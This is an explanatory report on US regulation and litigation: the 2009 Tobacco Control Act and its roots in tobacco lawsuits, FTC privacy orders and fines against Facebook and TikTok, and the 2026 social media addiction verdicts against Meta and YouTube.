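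The companies later argued that FDA regulation under the 2009 Act made Kessler's orders unnecessary. She refused to lift them in 2011, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Judge Slaps Down Tobacco Industry Effort to Evade Sanctions* (2011), reasoning that the Act did not remove the likelihood that the companies would commit fraud again.

### Why Philip Morris supported regulation

Philip Morris had opposed the FDA's 1996 rule, but from about 2000 it said publicly that it wanted Congress to give the agency authority over tobacco. It negotiated a bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's main brand.

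Philip Morris said that it wanted clear and consistent rules for the whole industry. Several terms of the Act also suited a company that sold about half of the country's cigarettes:

- **Advertising limits.** A smaller company needs advertisements to persuade Marlboro smokers to switch. The market leader has less to gain from them.
- **Review of new products.** Cigarettes already on sale on February 15, 2007, can stay on the market without FDA permission. A newer product must be substantially equivalent to an older one or pass a scientific review.
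- **Claims of lower risk.** A company needs extensive evidence before it can advertise a product as less harmful, and a large company can more easily afford the research.
- **Limits on the FDA.** The agency cannot ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero, so the company knew that its main business would survive.

These terms do not prove the company's motive, and public health groups wanted most of them for their own reasons. A review of new products, for instance, prevents companies from introducing another "light" cigarette with no evidence behind it. Philip Morris also needed to repair its reputation with juries and the public after a decade of damaging documents, and by supporting regulation it could present itself as changed. Unlike in 1997, it got no limit on smokers' lawsuits in return.

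### What the Act contains

The Senate passed an early version of the Tobacco Control Act in 2004, but House and Senate negotiators dropped it from a larger tax bill. The House passed a later version in 2008, but President George W. Bush's administration opposed it. President Barack Obama's administration supported the legislation in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation*. The Senate approved it by 79 votes to 17 on June 11, the House accepted the Senate's text the next day, and Obama signed it on June 22.

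The Act avoids the problem in *Brown & Williamson* by creating a separate chapter of law for tobacco. The FDA now asks whether a rule or a new product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health," considering both smokers and people who might start, instead of whether cigarettes are safe, which they could never be. A product that helps a few smokers quit but attracts many teenagers could fail this test.

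Under this standard the FDA can limit nicotine and other ingredients, inspect factories, order recalls and restrict marketing. U.S. Congress' *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009) also set some rules that needed no decision by the agency. One was a ban on cigarettes with flavors such as cherry, chocolate and clove, which took effect three months after the Act passed. R.J. Reynolds had agreed with a group of states in 2006 to stop selling flavored cigarettes, and the Act extended that restriction to every company. Menthol, by far the most popular flavor, was exempt, although the FDA could act on it later.

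Since June 2010, companies have needed FDA permission to describe a cigarette as "light," "mild" or "low." Judge Kessler had issued a similar order four years earlier, but it was still suspended pending appeal when the statutory restriction took effect. Companies then identified the same products by color, so Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold.

Congress also did not allow the FDA to ban cigarettes, remove all their nicotine, require a prescription for them, forbid sales by a particular kind of shop, or raise the minimum purchase age above 18. Congress itself raised the age to 21 in 2019.

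Tobacco companies pay for the FDA's tobacco regulation through fees, which are divided by market share and have totaled $712 million a year since 2019. A settlement can fund enforcement by an attorney general's office for a few years, as the Master Settlement Agreement's $50 million fund did, but these fees have no end date.

The Act restricted lawsuits and state laws less than the 1969 label act had. States may adopt stricter rules on the sale, use and promotion of tobacco, though not on the product's design or its federal labels. They may now regulate when, where and how companies advertise cigarettes, but not the content of the advertisements. The Act leaves state product liability law unchanged.

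| Subject | 1997 proposal | McCain bill before the Senate's amendments | MSA, 1998 | 2009 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | $368.5 billion over 25 years | $516 billion over 25 years | $206 billion through 2025 | Fees for FDA regulation |
| FDA authority over cigarettes | Yes | Yes, with fewer limits | No | Yes |
| Penalty if youth smoking stays high | Up to $2 billion a year | Up to about $4 billion a year | None | None |
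| Protection from lawsuits | No class actions, no punitive damages for past conduct, yearly cap | Yearly cap of $8 billion and no addiction claims | States' past claims and future money claims released | None |
| Who is bound | All companies, but only signatories by the advertising limits | All companies, with signatories accepting further limits | Signatories | All companies |

Congress wrote into the Act that it should not be read as setting a precedent for "any other industry, situation, circumstance, or legal action." This clause can discourage a judge from applying the Act's reasoning to another business, but it cannot stop Congress or a state legislature from copying the Act. The same section leaves existing agreements and consent decrees in force, so cigarette companies still have to obey the Master Settlement Agreement.

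### Speech limits that the settlement had avoided

The companies had waived their constitutional objections to the MSA's marketing limits, but governments that imposed similar limits by law had to defend them in court.

The Massachusetts billboard rule in *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001) took its 1,000-foot distance from the FDA's 1996 rule. The U.S. Supreme Court found the Massachusetts rule preempted for cigarettes, but the label act does not cover cigars and smokeless tobacco, so the Court had to decide whether the rule violated the First Amendment for those products. A government may restrict truthful advertising for a legal product only if the restriction directly serves an important purpose and is not much broader than necessary. The Court accepted that protecting children was important and that advertising influenced them. But by the companies' figures, the rule would have covered about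 nine-tenths of Boston, Worcester and Springfield, leaving few places to advertise to adults. The Court struck down the rule but upheld others that kept tobacco behind the counter.

Congress knew in 2009 that the FDA's 1996 rule could violate the First Amendment. The Act required the FDA to reissue the rule and included findings that it was narrow enough to be constitutional. Courts give weight to such findings but do not have to accept them. The FDA left out the rule's ban on outdoor advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. In 2012 the federal appeals court for Kentucky and nearby states struck down the requirement that advertisements use only black text on white, because it also prohibited pictures that had no appeal to children.

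The racketeering judgment helped the government defend other parts of the Act. When companies challenged the FDA's power to review claims of lower risk, Joseph McKinley, a federal judge in Kentucky, upheld it. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, he cited Kessler's ruling and the history of "light" cigarettes as reasons the government could demand proof before companies made such claims. Limits on what companies say about a product are easier to defend if a court has already found that the companies lied.

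The Act's requirement for new warning labels has been harder to put into effect. It called for warnings with color pictures, covering the top half of the front and back of each pack. The FDA chose nine pictures in 2011, including one of a man smoking through a hole in his throat. In 2012 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the agency had not shown that the pictures would reduce smoking. The FDA started again and issued eleven new warnings in 2020. A Texas judge struck them down in December 2022, and the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in March 2024. The Texas court suspended the warnings in January 2025, this time because of a dispute over the FDA's powers under the statute, so packs still carried the text Congress wrote in 1984.

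The 1997 proposal would have avoided much of this delay. The companies would have accepted large warnings, though without pictures, in consent decrees. Those decrees would have kept the warnings in force even if Congress later dropped its own requirement. The MSA did not include warnings, so the companies remained free to challenge warning requirements in court.

### How much of the Act came from the lawsuits

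The strongest evidence that the litigation shaped the Act is the Act's text. Several of its opening findings follow almost word for word the preamble of the 1997 proposal, which the lawyers who tried to settle the state suits had written. Both describe underage tobacco use as a "pediatric disease," state that experts agree tobacco is inherently dangerous, and explain that earlier limits on marketing failed.

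Three other findings cite Kessler's 2006 judgment. They state that the companies continued to market to young people, that they spent more on promotion after the MSA in ways that encouraged children to smoke, and that they controlled nicotine levels to sustain addiction. Congress used her findings to argue that the earlier settlement had not done enough. But the Senate had passed a similar bill in 2004, so her findings strengthened the case for a law that most senators already supported.

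Much of the Act's content also came from the FDA. The lawyers took most of the 1997 marketing limits from the agency's 1996 rule, and the Act ordered the FDA to issue that rule again. The agency had first issued the rule after its own investigation, before any state had won money from the industry. The companies' successful lawsuit against the FDA, *Brown & Williamson*, then made a statute necessary. Without that lawsuit, the agency might have regulated cigarettes under the 1938 law, and Congress might never have acted.

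The bill's progress from 2004 to 2009 depended mostly on politics. In 2004 Congress ended the tobacco quota system and paid farmers for their quotas, removing one of the disputes that had burdened the McCain bill. Philip Morris's support for the bill divided an industry that had been united in 1998. The 2008 elections brought in a president who favored the bill and gave his party larger majorities in Congress.

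The MSA's contribution is hard to judge because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without it. By settling the states' claims, it removed the largest sums of money from the debate, so Congress could vote on regulation alone. It may also have delayed that vote, since the attorneys general had been the most energetic supporters of a national law and most of them had now settled.

The lawsuits were an important cause of the Act but not sufficient on their own. They supplied a draft of the legislation and a public record of deception, and they were probably part of why Philip Morris came to support regulation. The idea of regulating cigarettes through the FDA came from the agency, and later events outside the plaintiffs' control brought the votes. A similar wave of lawsuits against another industry could produce as much evidence without leading to a statute.

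### FDA regulation in 2026

Tobacco Control Laws' *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* lists the Act as still in effect in March 2026. The Act has adapted to new products better than the MSA. The FDA extended its authority to e-cigarettes in 2016, and in 2022 Congress added products made with synthetic nicotine, which does not come from tobacco. The FDA has refused to authorize most flavored e-cigarettes. In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for the agency in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*, rejecting a lower court's view that it had unfairly changed its requirements for applicants.

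The FDA has used its power over cigarettes much less. The Act gave a scientific committee one year to report on menthol, and in 2011 the committee concluded that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. The agency did not propose a ban until 2022. The Biden administration postponed the decision, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, the FDA proposed cutting the nicotine in cigarettes by more than 90 percent, low enough that they would probably no longer be addictive. Under the Act, a standard like this normally cannot take effect until at least a year after the FDA finalizes it, and companies can challenge it in court.

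Staff cuts have also weakened the agency. In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services removed Brian King, the director of the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products, and dismissed many of the center's employees, including people who wrote its regulations. The cuts did not save taxpayers money, because the center runs on fees from tobacco companies.

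## Federal fines and orders against Facebook and TikTok

The FDA regulates tobacco under a statute that covers every manufacturer, while federal oversight of how Facebook and TikTok handle personal data has come mostly from orders against one company at a time. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtains these orders under the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, which requires an online service to get a parent's consent before it knowingly collects personal information from a child under 13.

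A company can owe a civil penalty for its first violation of the COPPA rules. Under the FTC Act, a company that deceives its customers usually owes a penalty only if it violates an earlier FTC order against it. Facebook therefore paid nothing in its first privacy case and $5 billion in its second.

### Facebook under the 2012 order

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public or sharing it. In December 2009, for example, Facebook changed its site so that friend lists some users had hidden became visible to anyone. Facebook settled, and a 20-year order took effect in August 2012. According to Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty*, the order prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting how it protected and shared personal information, and required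 a reasonable privacy program. Facebook also had to get users' express consent before sharing data more widely than their settings allowed, and to hire an outside auditor every two years.

The audits missed Facebook's best-known privacy failure. A personality quiz on Facebook had collected data on as many as 87 million people, most of whom had never taken it but had a friend who did. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of this in December 2015, yet the auditor concluded in its report on the two years to February 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working. The story became widely known in March 2018, and the FTC opened an investigation that month.

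The government's July 2019 complaint alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by letting app developers collect data about users' friends, even friends who had restricted who could see their information. Facebook announced an end to the practice in 2014, but it gave existing apps another year and let some companies continue until 2018. The complaint alleged that Facebook had also broken the order by misleading tens of millions of users about whether facial recognition was on by default. It separately accused Facebook of using phone numbers that people had supplied for account security to target advertisements.

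### The $5 billion settlement

The FTC announced the settlement on July 24, 2019, and described the sum as one of the largest penalties the U.S. government had ever assessed for any violation. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing. The new order was also to last 20 years, and it changed how the company was run:

- A committee of independent directors would oversee privacy, and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could not remove its members alone.
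- Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers would have to certify regularly that the company was following the order. MPR News (2019) reported that a false certification could expose him to civil or criminal penalties.
- Facebook would have to review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launch.
- An outside assessor would examine the privacy program every two years, with the FTC able to approve or remove the assessor.
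- Facebook could no longer use phone numbers collected for security to target advertisements, and would need consent for new uses of facial recognition.

The commissioners approved the deal by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, who dissented, objected that it did not change Facebook's business of collecting personal data to sell advertising, which had given the company the motive to break the first order. He also criticized the release for protecting Facebook's executives from claims that had never been described to the public. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, also thought the release too broad and would have taken Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. The majority replied that a trial would have taken years and that no judge was likely to impose a penalty close to $5 billion.

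The FTC could not have been sure of winning requirements for board committees and personal certifications at trial, but settling meant that Zuckerberg never had to testify in the case and that the public saw much less of the evidence.

Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia approved the settlement in *U.S. v. Facebook, Inc.* (2020). He found the alleged conduct stunning and wrote that it raised doubts about whether the country's privacy laws were adequate. He added that these concerns were largely for Congress. In July 2022 a House committee approved a general privacy bill 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it.

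Facebook did change some features. It stopped using users' security phone numbers for advertising, and in 2021 it shut down its facial recognition system and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. The order was only one possible reason for the shutdown, since Facebook had also agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over the same system. Developers' access to data about users' friends, the largest leak, had mostly ended before the 2019 settlement.

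The order did not limit how much data Facebook could collect for its own use, how it ranked posts, or how long it tried to keep people on the site. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, could also use data from new products in its advertising business. In October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI chatbots to personalize advertisements. Thirty-six organizations argued in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Call for FTC Oversight, Investigation, and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) that the plan conflicted with the 2020 order.

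### The FTC's attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC proposed adding terms to the order. The most important would stop Meta from making money from data about people under 18, and another would pause new products until the assessor confirmed that the privacy program met the order's requirements. The FTC cited the assessor's findings of serious gaps in that program. It also alleged that Meta had let developers keep receiving some users' data until mid-2020, after promising in 2018 to cut off apps that a person had not used for 90 days. Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children, had allegedly let some of them talk to people their parents had not approved.

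The FTC sought to change its own order instead of asking a judge to modify the consent judgment. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause* explains that the FTC Act allows the agency to reopen its orders when facts or law have changed or the public interest requires it. Kelly had entered the judgment against Meta in 2020, and the FTC had then issued its own order containing the privacy rules.

All three sitting commissioners voted for the proposal, but Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from "Monetizing" Minors' Data* criticized it as a large expansion of the existing order. MediaPost's *FTC Seeks To Prohibit Facebook From Harnessing Minors' Data* reported that one of the three, Alvaro Bedoya, also had doubts and thought the FTC had to connect the original order, the later violations and the new terms. He questioned what faults in Messenger Kids had to do with a ban on profiting from all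 minors' data, and noted that Meta had resolved those faults before the 2020 order took effect.

Meta (2024) went further, arguing that the proposed terms went beyond any reasonable "modification" and that the FTC's internal process denied it a jury trial. It also asked the courts to stop the proceeding. In March 2024 the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington, noted that Meta had agreed to reopen the 2012 case and had waived its right to challenge the resulting order. The court did not see how due process could excuse Meta from an order it had accepted. In January 2025 the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025) confirmed the agency's view that it could change the order.

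Meta had more success with the narrower argument that only a federal court could change the settlement. Judge Kelly had ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the FTC's order, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed in May 2025 and revived Meta's challenge, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the government was still asking the lower court to reject the challenge. The government's lawyers argued that Meta had negotiated in 2020 knowing that the law let the FTC modify its own orders.

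If the government wins, the FTC could update an order as a company's products change, although the company could still appeal. If Meta wins, such orders would be more like the Master Settlement Agreement, whose terms still reflect the products of 1998. Yuan and Swift (2026) reported in *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* that the case could end in a ban on using minors' data to target advertisements or train AI. Almost three years after the FTC proposed the new terms, however, none had taken effect.

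### The 2019 order against TikTok's predecessor

Musical.ly was an app on which people posted short videos set to music. Until October 2016 it let people see a list of other users within 50 miles and follow or message them. ByteDance, a Chinese company, bought Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok in 2018. In February 2019 the government sued the app's owners under COPPA, alleging that many users were under 13 and that thousands of parents had complained about accounts their children had opened without their knowledge.

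The parties settled before the government filed suit, and a judge entered their agreement as an order in March 2019. The company paid $5.7 million, then a record for a children's privacy case. It had to delete underage users' personal information and, according to *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m* (Constantin, 2026), take down every video made by a child under 13. The order also bound the company's successors, much as the MSA binds anyone who buys a cigarette brand from an original signatory.

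Most of the supervision under the TikTok order lasts ten years. ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ ties a quarter of TikTok's $400 million* describes duties to report changes in the company's structure and to keep complaints and copies of the pages that collect children's data. In the published draft, the ban on breaking the COPPA rules and the government's right to demand documents have no end date.

In August 2024 the Justice Department sued TikTok and ByteDance on the FTC's behalf. *United States of America, Plaintiff, v. ByteDance Ltd* accuses them of "flagrantly violating COPPA" and the 2019 order. The suit alleged that TikTok knowingly let children open ordinary accounts, collected their data without telling their parents, and often ignored parents' requests to delete it. Human reviewers allegedly spent an average of five to seven seconds deciding whether an account belonged to a child. No court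 decided whether these allegations were true.

### The request to end the order

On August 21, 2026, the Justice Department announced that TikTok would pay $400 million to settle the 2024 case. TikTok owed $300 million immediately and would owe the other $100 million only if a court ended the 2019 order. The same day, the department asked a court to end the order.

The department argued that an order about a foreign-owned company's conduct before 2019 now restricted a different company, because American investors had taken control of TikTok's U.S. business in January 2026, leaving ByteDance with 19.9 percent (PPC Land, 2026). It also argued that TikTok had improved its age checks. TikTok once let people sign up through Google or Facebook without giving a date of birth, but now asked everyone for one and banned users who did not respond or gave an age under 13. Software also searched profiles,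 captions and private messages for signs that a user was younger than claimed, and human reviewers checked the flagged accounts. The department added that TikTok would still have to obey COPPA without the order.

But the company's declaration to the court did not estimate how many children under 13 remained on the app, so the judge could not tell how well these checks worked. Without the order, COPPA would still apply, but the government would lose its rights to reports and interviews, and it would have to bring a new lawsuit over any violation instead of asking the judge to hold TikTok in contempt.

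Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, objected in its *Statement on the DOJ's $400 million settlement with TikTok & ByteDance* (2026) that TikTok would have no duties beyond existing law. The Justice Department credited the company with stronger protections for young people, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Unless the settlement requires TikTok to keep those protections, the company could later weaken them while still complying with COPPA.

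Judge George Wu, who was already hearing the 2024 case, took over the request. *DOJ's $100m bid to lift TikTok child privacy order faces rejection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he issued a 16-page tentative ruling against it on September 18. Nobody had opposed the request, but Wu wanted evidence. He wrote that without more details about the settlement and the company's changes, he could not tell whether it was a "durable remedy" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). At the hearing three days later, Wu said he would not end the order just because the Justice Department asked (Law360, *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*).

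The request before Judge Wu concerned only the 2019 order, and the first $300 million did not depend on it. His tentative ruling left the government free to try again with more evidence. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) nevertheless describes the ruling as a rejection of the whole settlement.

A court order can therefore stay in force even when the government wants to end it. Companies have also failed to end such orders. In 2023 X Corp., which had taken over Twitter, asked a court to end or change Twitter's 2022 privacy order and to stop the FTC from questioning Elon Musk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused in its *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023). However, Wu cannot make the Justice Department investigate TikTok or ask for contempt sanctions, and parents cannot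 enforce the TikTok order themselves. TikTok's duties last until 2029 or later, but their practical effect depends on the Justice Department, which has said they are unnecessary.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. A fine deters the violation when

*F × p > G*

where *F* is the size of the fine, *p* is the chance that the company will have to pay it, and *G* is the profit from breaking the rule. If a violation would earn $100 million and the company has a one-in-four chance of paying, the fine has to exceed $400 million.

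Facebook's revenue in 2019 was $70.7 billion, so its $5 billion penalty equaled about 7 percent of the year's revenue, or 26 days of sales. Revenue is not the same as the gain from a violation, but it gives a sense of scale:

| Chance of paying | Largest gain a $5 billion fine would deter | Share of 2019 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $5 billion | 7.1 percent |
| 50 percent | $2.5 billion | 3.5 percent |
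| 25 percent | $1.25 billion | 1.8 percent |
| 10 percent | $500 million | 0.7 percent |

The alleged violations also lasted much longer than a year. Facebook took in about $162 billion from 2013 to 2018. If breaking the order raised revenue by just over 3 percent in those years at little extra cost, the company would have profited even if it had been certain to pay the $5 billion fine. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the actual gain. Chopra thought a careful estimate would have been well above $5 billion, and he faulted the FTC for settling without one.

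The 2019 penalty against Musical.ly was far too small to deter a company of TikTok's size. Even if a company were certain to pay it, a $5.7 million penalty would deter only violations that earn less than that. The $400 million settlement is about 70 times larger, but Fairplay compared it with annual revenue of $33 billion, of which it would be 1.2 percent, or a little over four days' sales. ComplexDiscovery notes that Fairplay did not define which parts of the business the revenue figure covers.

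The formula leaves out several harms to the company that make a fine more effective than its size suggests. Bad publicity can drive away users and advertisers. An investigation can also uncover evidence for other plaintiffs. Facebook paid another $100 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission for misleading investors about the misuse of data, and agreed in 2022 to pay users $725 million to settle a class action that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica affair. Senior managers lose time to document requests and testimony, and may fear questioning under oath more than a payment from company funds. An order also exposes the company to penalties for conduct that would have brought no fine the first time.

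Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Facebook paid in 2020 for conduct that had begun in 2012. If a company can earn 8 percent a year on its money, a $5 billion fine due in six years costs it about $3.2 billion today. Shareholders also bear most of the cost, while the managers who approved the conduct may already have collected their bonuses. A chief executive who must personally certify compliance has more reason to care about it.

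TikTok's conditional payment gives a rough measure of what supervision costs a company. Constantin points out that the $100 million tied to ending the 2019 order was about 17 times the original penalty, though the order's ten-year duties had only two and a half years left. TikTok would presumably not have agreed to that condition if the order were a formality. But the parties did not say how they set the sum, so some of it may have been for settling the 2024 claims.

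### What fines do well

An agency can often win a settlement faster than a legislature can pass a law. The FTC announced Facebook's penalty 16 months after opening its investigation. The federal racketeering case against the cigarette companies took almost seven years to reach a judgment, and Congress passed the Tobacco Control Act eleven years after the McCain bill failed. But settlements are slower to adapt to new conduct, because a company that signs one to end a case has little reason to sign again when the agency wants more. The attempt to tighten Meta's order, for example, has stalled.

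Federal privacy penalties normally go to the Treasury, not the FTC, although supporters also say that fines pay for enforcement. In May 2026 ABC News reported that the Trump administration planned to spend the TikTok money on "beautification" projects in Washington, D.C., according to Dawn's *US nears $400m settlement with TikTok over child privacy* (2026). By contrast, the FDA's tobacco program receives annual fees from the industry. Some states reserve penalties for enforcement. California, for example, requires the money from suits under its Unfair Competition Law to go toward enforcing consumer protection laws.

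The strongest argument for fines is that they often come with orders that make later violations easier to detect. A good audit raises *p* in the formula, the chance of paying. If *p* rises from 10 to 50 percent, the same $5 billion fine deters violations that gain the company up to $2.5 billion, instead of $500 million. This works only if the auditor checks thoroughly and the agency acts on the findings. Facebook's first auditor approved its controls after the company had learned of the Cambridge Analytica leak. Under the 2020 order, a different assessor reported serious weaknesses within its first review period, and the FTC used that report to justify the proposal it still has not been able to implement.

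## The 2026 trials of Meta and YouTube

The FTC's orders dealt with personal data and did not stop Facebook and TikTok from keeping children scrolling for as long as they could. Families, school districts and states challenged this practice in thousands of lawsuits. A Santa Fe jury found Meta liable on March 24, 2026, and a Los Angeles jury found both Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable the next day. Before winning these verdicts, the plaintiffs had to overcome Section 230.

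### Design claims and Section 230

A person libeled in a reader's letter can sue the newspaper that printed it. Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts there, so a person libeled in an online comment can sue the commenter but usually not the website. Congress wrote the rule in 1996 because courts had held services that voluntarily removed some offensive posts liable for others they missed, and this gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Technology companies then used the law for decades to end lawsuits at the earliest stage, as Wietlispach describes.

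Section 230 protects a company only if the claim treats it as a publisher and someone else supplied the content. A *design claim* tries to avoid both conditions by blaming the way the company built its product. In 2017 three boys died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at 123 miles per hour. One of them had just used a Snapchat filter that recorded their speed, and their parents argued that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, let the parents' suit proceed because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product had nothing to do with editing or removing users' posts.

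Endless scrolling is a harder case because the feed would be empty without other people's posts. Plaintiffs answer that it holds a child's attention whatever the posts are about. Meta told the Ninth Circuit that such claims go to "the heart of what the statute intends to protect" (Atkins, 2026, *Section 230 Knocks Down Addiction MDL, Meta Tells 9th Circ*).

The Third Circuit took a different approach in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died copying a choking "challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had shown her. The court held that the algorithm's recommendations were TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover. That reasoning is risky for plaintiffs, because a company can claim First Amendment protection for its own expression.

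### What the California judges allowed

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits in Oakland, ruled on the apps' features one by one in November 2023. She let families sue over weak age checks, poor parental controls, missing tools for limiting one's own use, and obstacles to deleting an account. She ruled that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds, engagement algorithms, the lack of default time limits, and the recommendation of children's accounts to adults. She also allowed plaintiffs to argue that the companies should have warned users about their products' dangers. In later rulings on the states' and school districts' suits, she was skeptical of this "novel" theory but let it proceed "for now."

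Carolyn Kuhl, the state judge in charge of the Los Angeles suits, divided the claims differently in October 2023. She dismissed the product liability claims, which treated the apps as defective products, but allowed claims that the companies had designed the apps negligently and that Meta had concealed risks.

Meta and TikTok appealed some of Gonzalez Rogers's rulings before any trial. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeals in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) because Section 230 gives a company a defense to liability, not a right to avoid trial. The companies can raise the defense again after a final judgment. Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) put the number of federal suits that could continue at more than 3,000, while The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026)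 put it at 2,400.

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Section 230 bars the design claims. Companies now have to hand over documents and defend themselves at trial before an appeals court answers that question, and any case that settles will leave it unanswered. However, Nevada's highest court has allowed design claims against TikTok, and Massachusetts's highest court allowed them against Meta in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*.

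The U.S. Supreme Court has never approved the theory. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), it agreed to consider whether Section 230 covers a platform's recommendations, then sent the case back without deciding. A future ruling for the companies could undo much of what plaintiffs won in 2026.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The first Los Angeles bellwether plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M., was 20 when her trial began. She had started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine. She said compulsive use of the apps had contributed to her depression, anxiety and distress about her appearance. She also sued TikTok and Snap, but both settled before the trial.

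Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, relied on the companies' internal documents. In one exchange, a Meta employee likened Instagram to a drug and called the staff "basically pushers." Google documents compared some of the company's products to a casino. Lanier also cited Project Myst, a Meta survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents. He said it found that children who had suffered trauma or stress were especially vulnerable to addiction, and that parental supervision made little difference. Mark Zuckerberg testified in person, which he did not have to do in the FTC case settled in 2019.

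Meta's lawyers used K.G.M.'s medical records to argue that her troubles came from bullying and conflict at home. YouTube's lawyers said their service was more like television than a social network and that she had not been addicted to it. Because of Section 230, Kuhl told jurors not to consider the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen. The jury therefore had to separate the effect of an endless feed from the effect of what was in it, which is difficult even for researchers.

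After nine days of deliberation, the jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn users. It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube, whereas the Cipollone jury in 1988 had assigned 80 percent to the smoker. The punitive damages followed the same 70–30 split.

| Company | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
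| Meta | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| Google (YouTube) | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Both | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |

Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, so its share of the verdict equals about nine minutes of advertising revenue. The verdict is more threatening because there are many similar cases. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $18 billion. Many plaintiffs would probably lose or win less, but a company deciding whether to settle has to consider the possibility of owing that much.

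The Los Angeles verdict awarded only money and did not require either company to change a feature, though a campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) said that it and the New Mexico verdict had ended the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children." Kuhl refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict on June 9, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that both companies had appealed by mid-July. No appeals court had ruled by early December.

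### New Mexico's two-part case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, seeking penalties and changes to the apps. A jury first found that Meta had misled the public about safety, in violation of the state's Unfair Practices Act. Jurors estimated that 75,000 people under 18 had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total.

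Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a separate trial without a jury on whether the platforms were a public nuisance. He ruled on August 6, 2026, in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, which a court can order to stop polluting but not to close. Biedscheid adopted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution. The harm was public because it spread to schools, hospitals and the police.

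One of the state's experts, Zachary Ward, estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. Ward based this on published research and a 2023 survey of students, adjusted for other influences. A survey taken at one time cannot easily show whether social media makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers use it more. Meta's experts testified that studies had not definitively proved causation. Biedscheid found their approach too narrow and concluded from the evidence as a whole that Meta was a substantial cause of the harm. He accepted that poverty, violence and other platforms also contributed.

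The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for reducing the harm, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state had proposed a 15-year plan, but he limited spending to five years, reduced the total to reflect Meta's market share, and excluded money for new hospitals or clinics. Unlike the Master Settlement Agreement, the order assigns every dollar of the fund to a category. Including the penalty, Meta owes $942 million, about a day and a half of its advertising revenue.

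Biedscheid also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram, which apply only to accounts in New Mexico:

| Subject | What he ordered | What he refused |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use by minors | A limit of 90 hours a month across both apps; like counts hidden unless a parent agrees; no notifications at night or during school hours, with exceptions for messages from connected users and urgent alerts | Changes to infinite scroll and autoplay |
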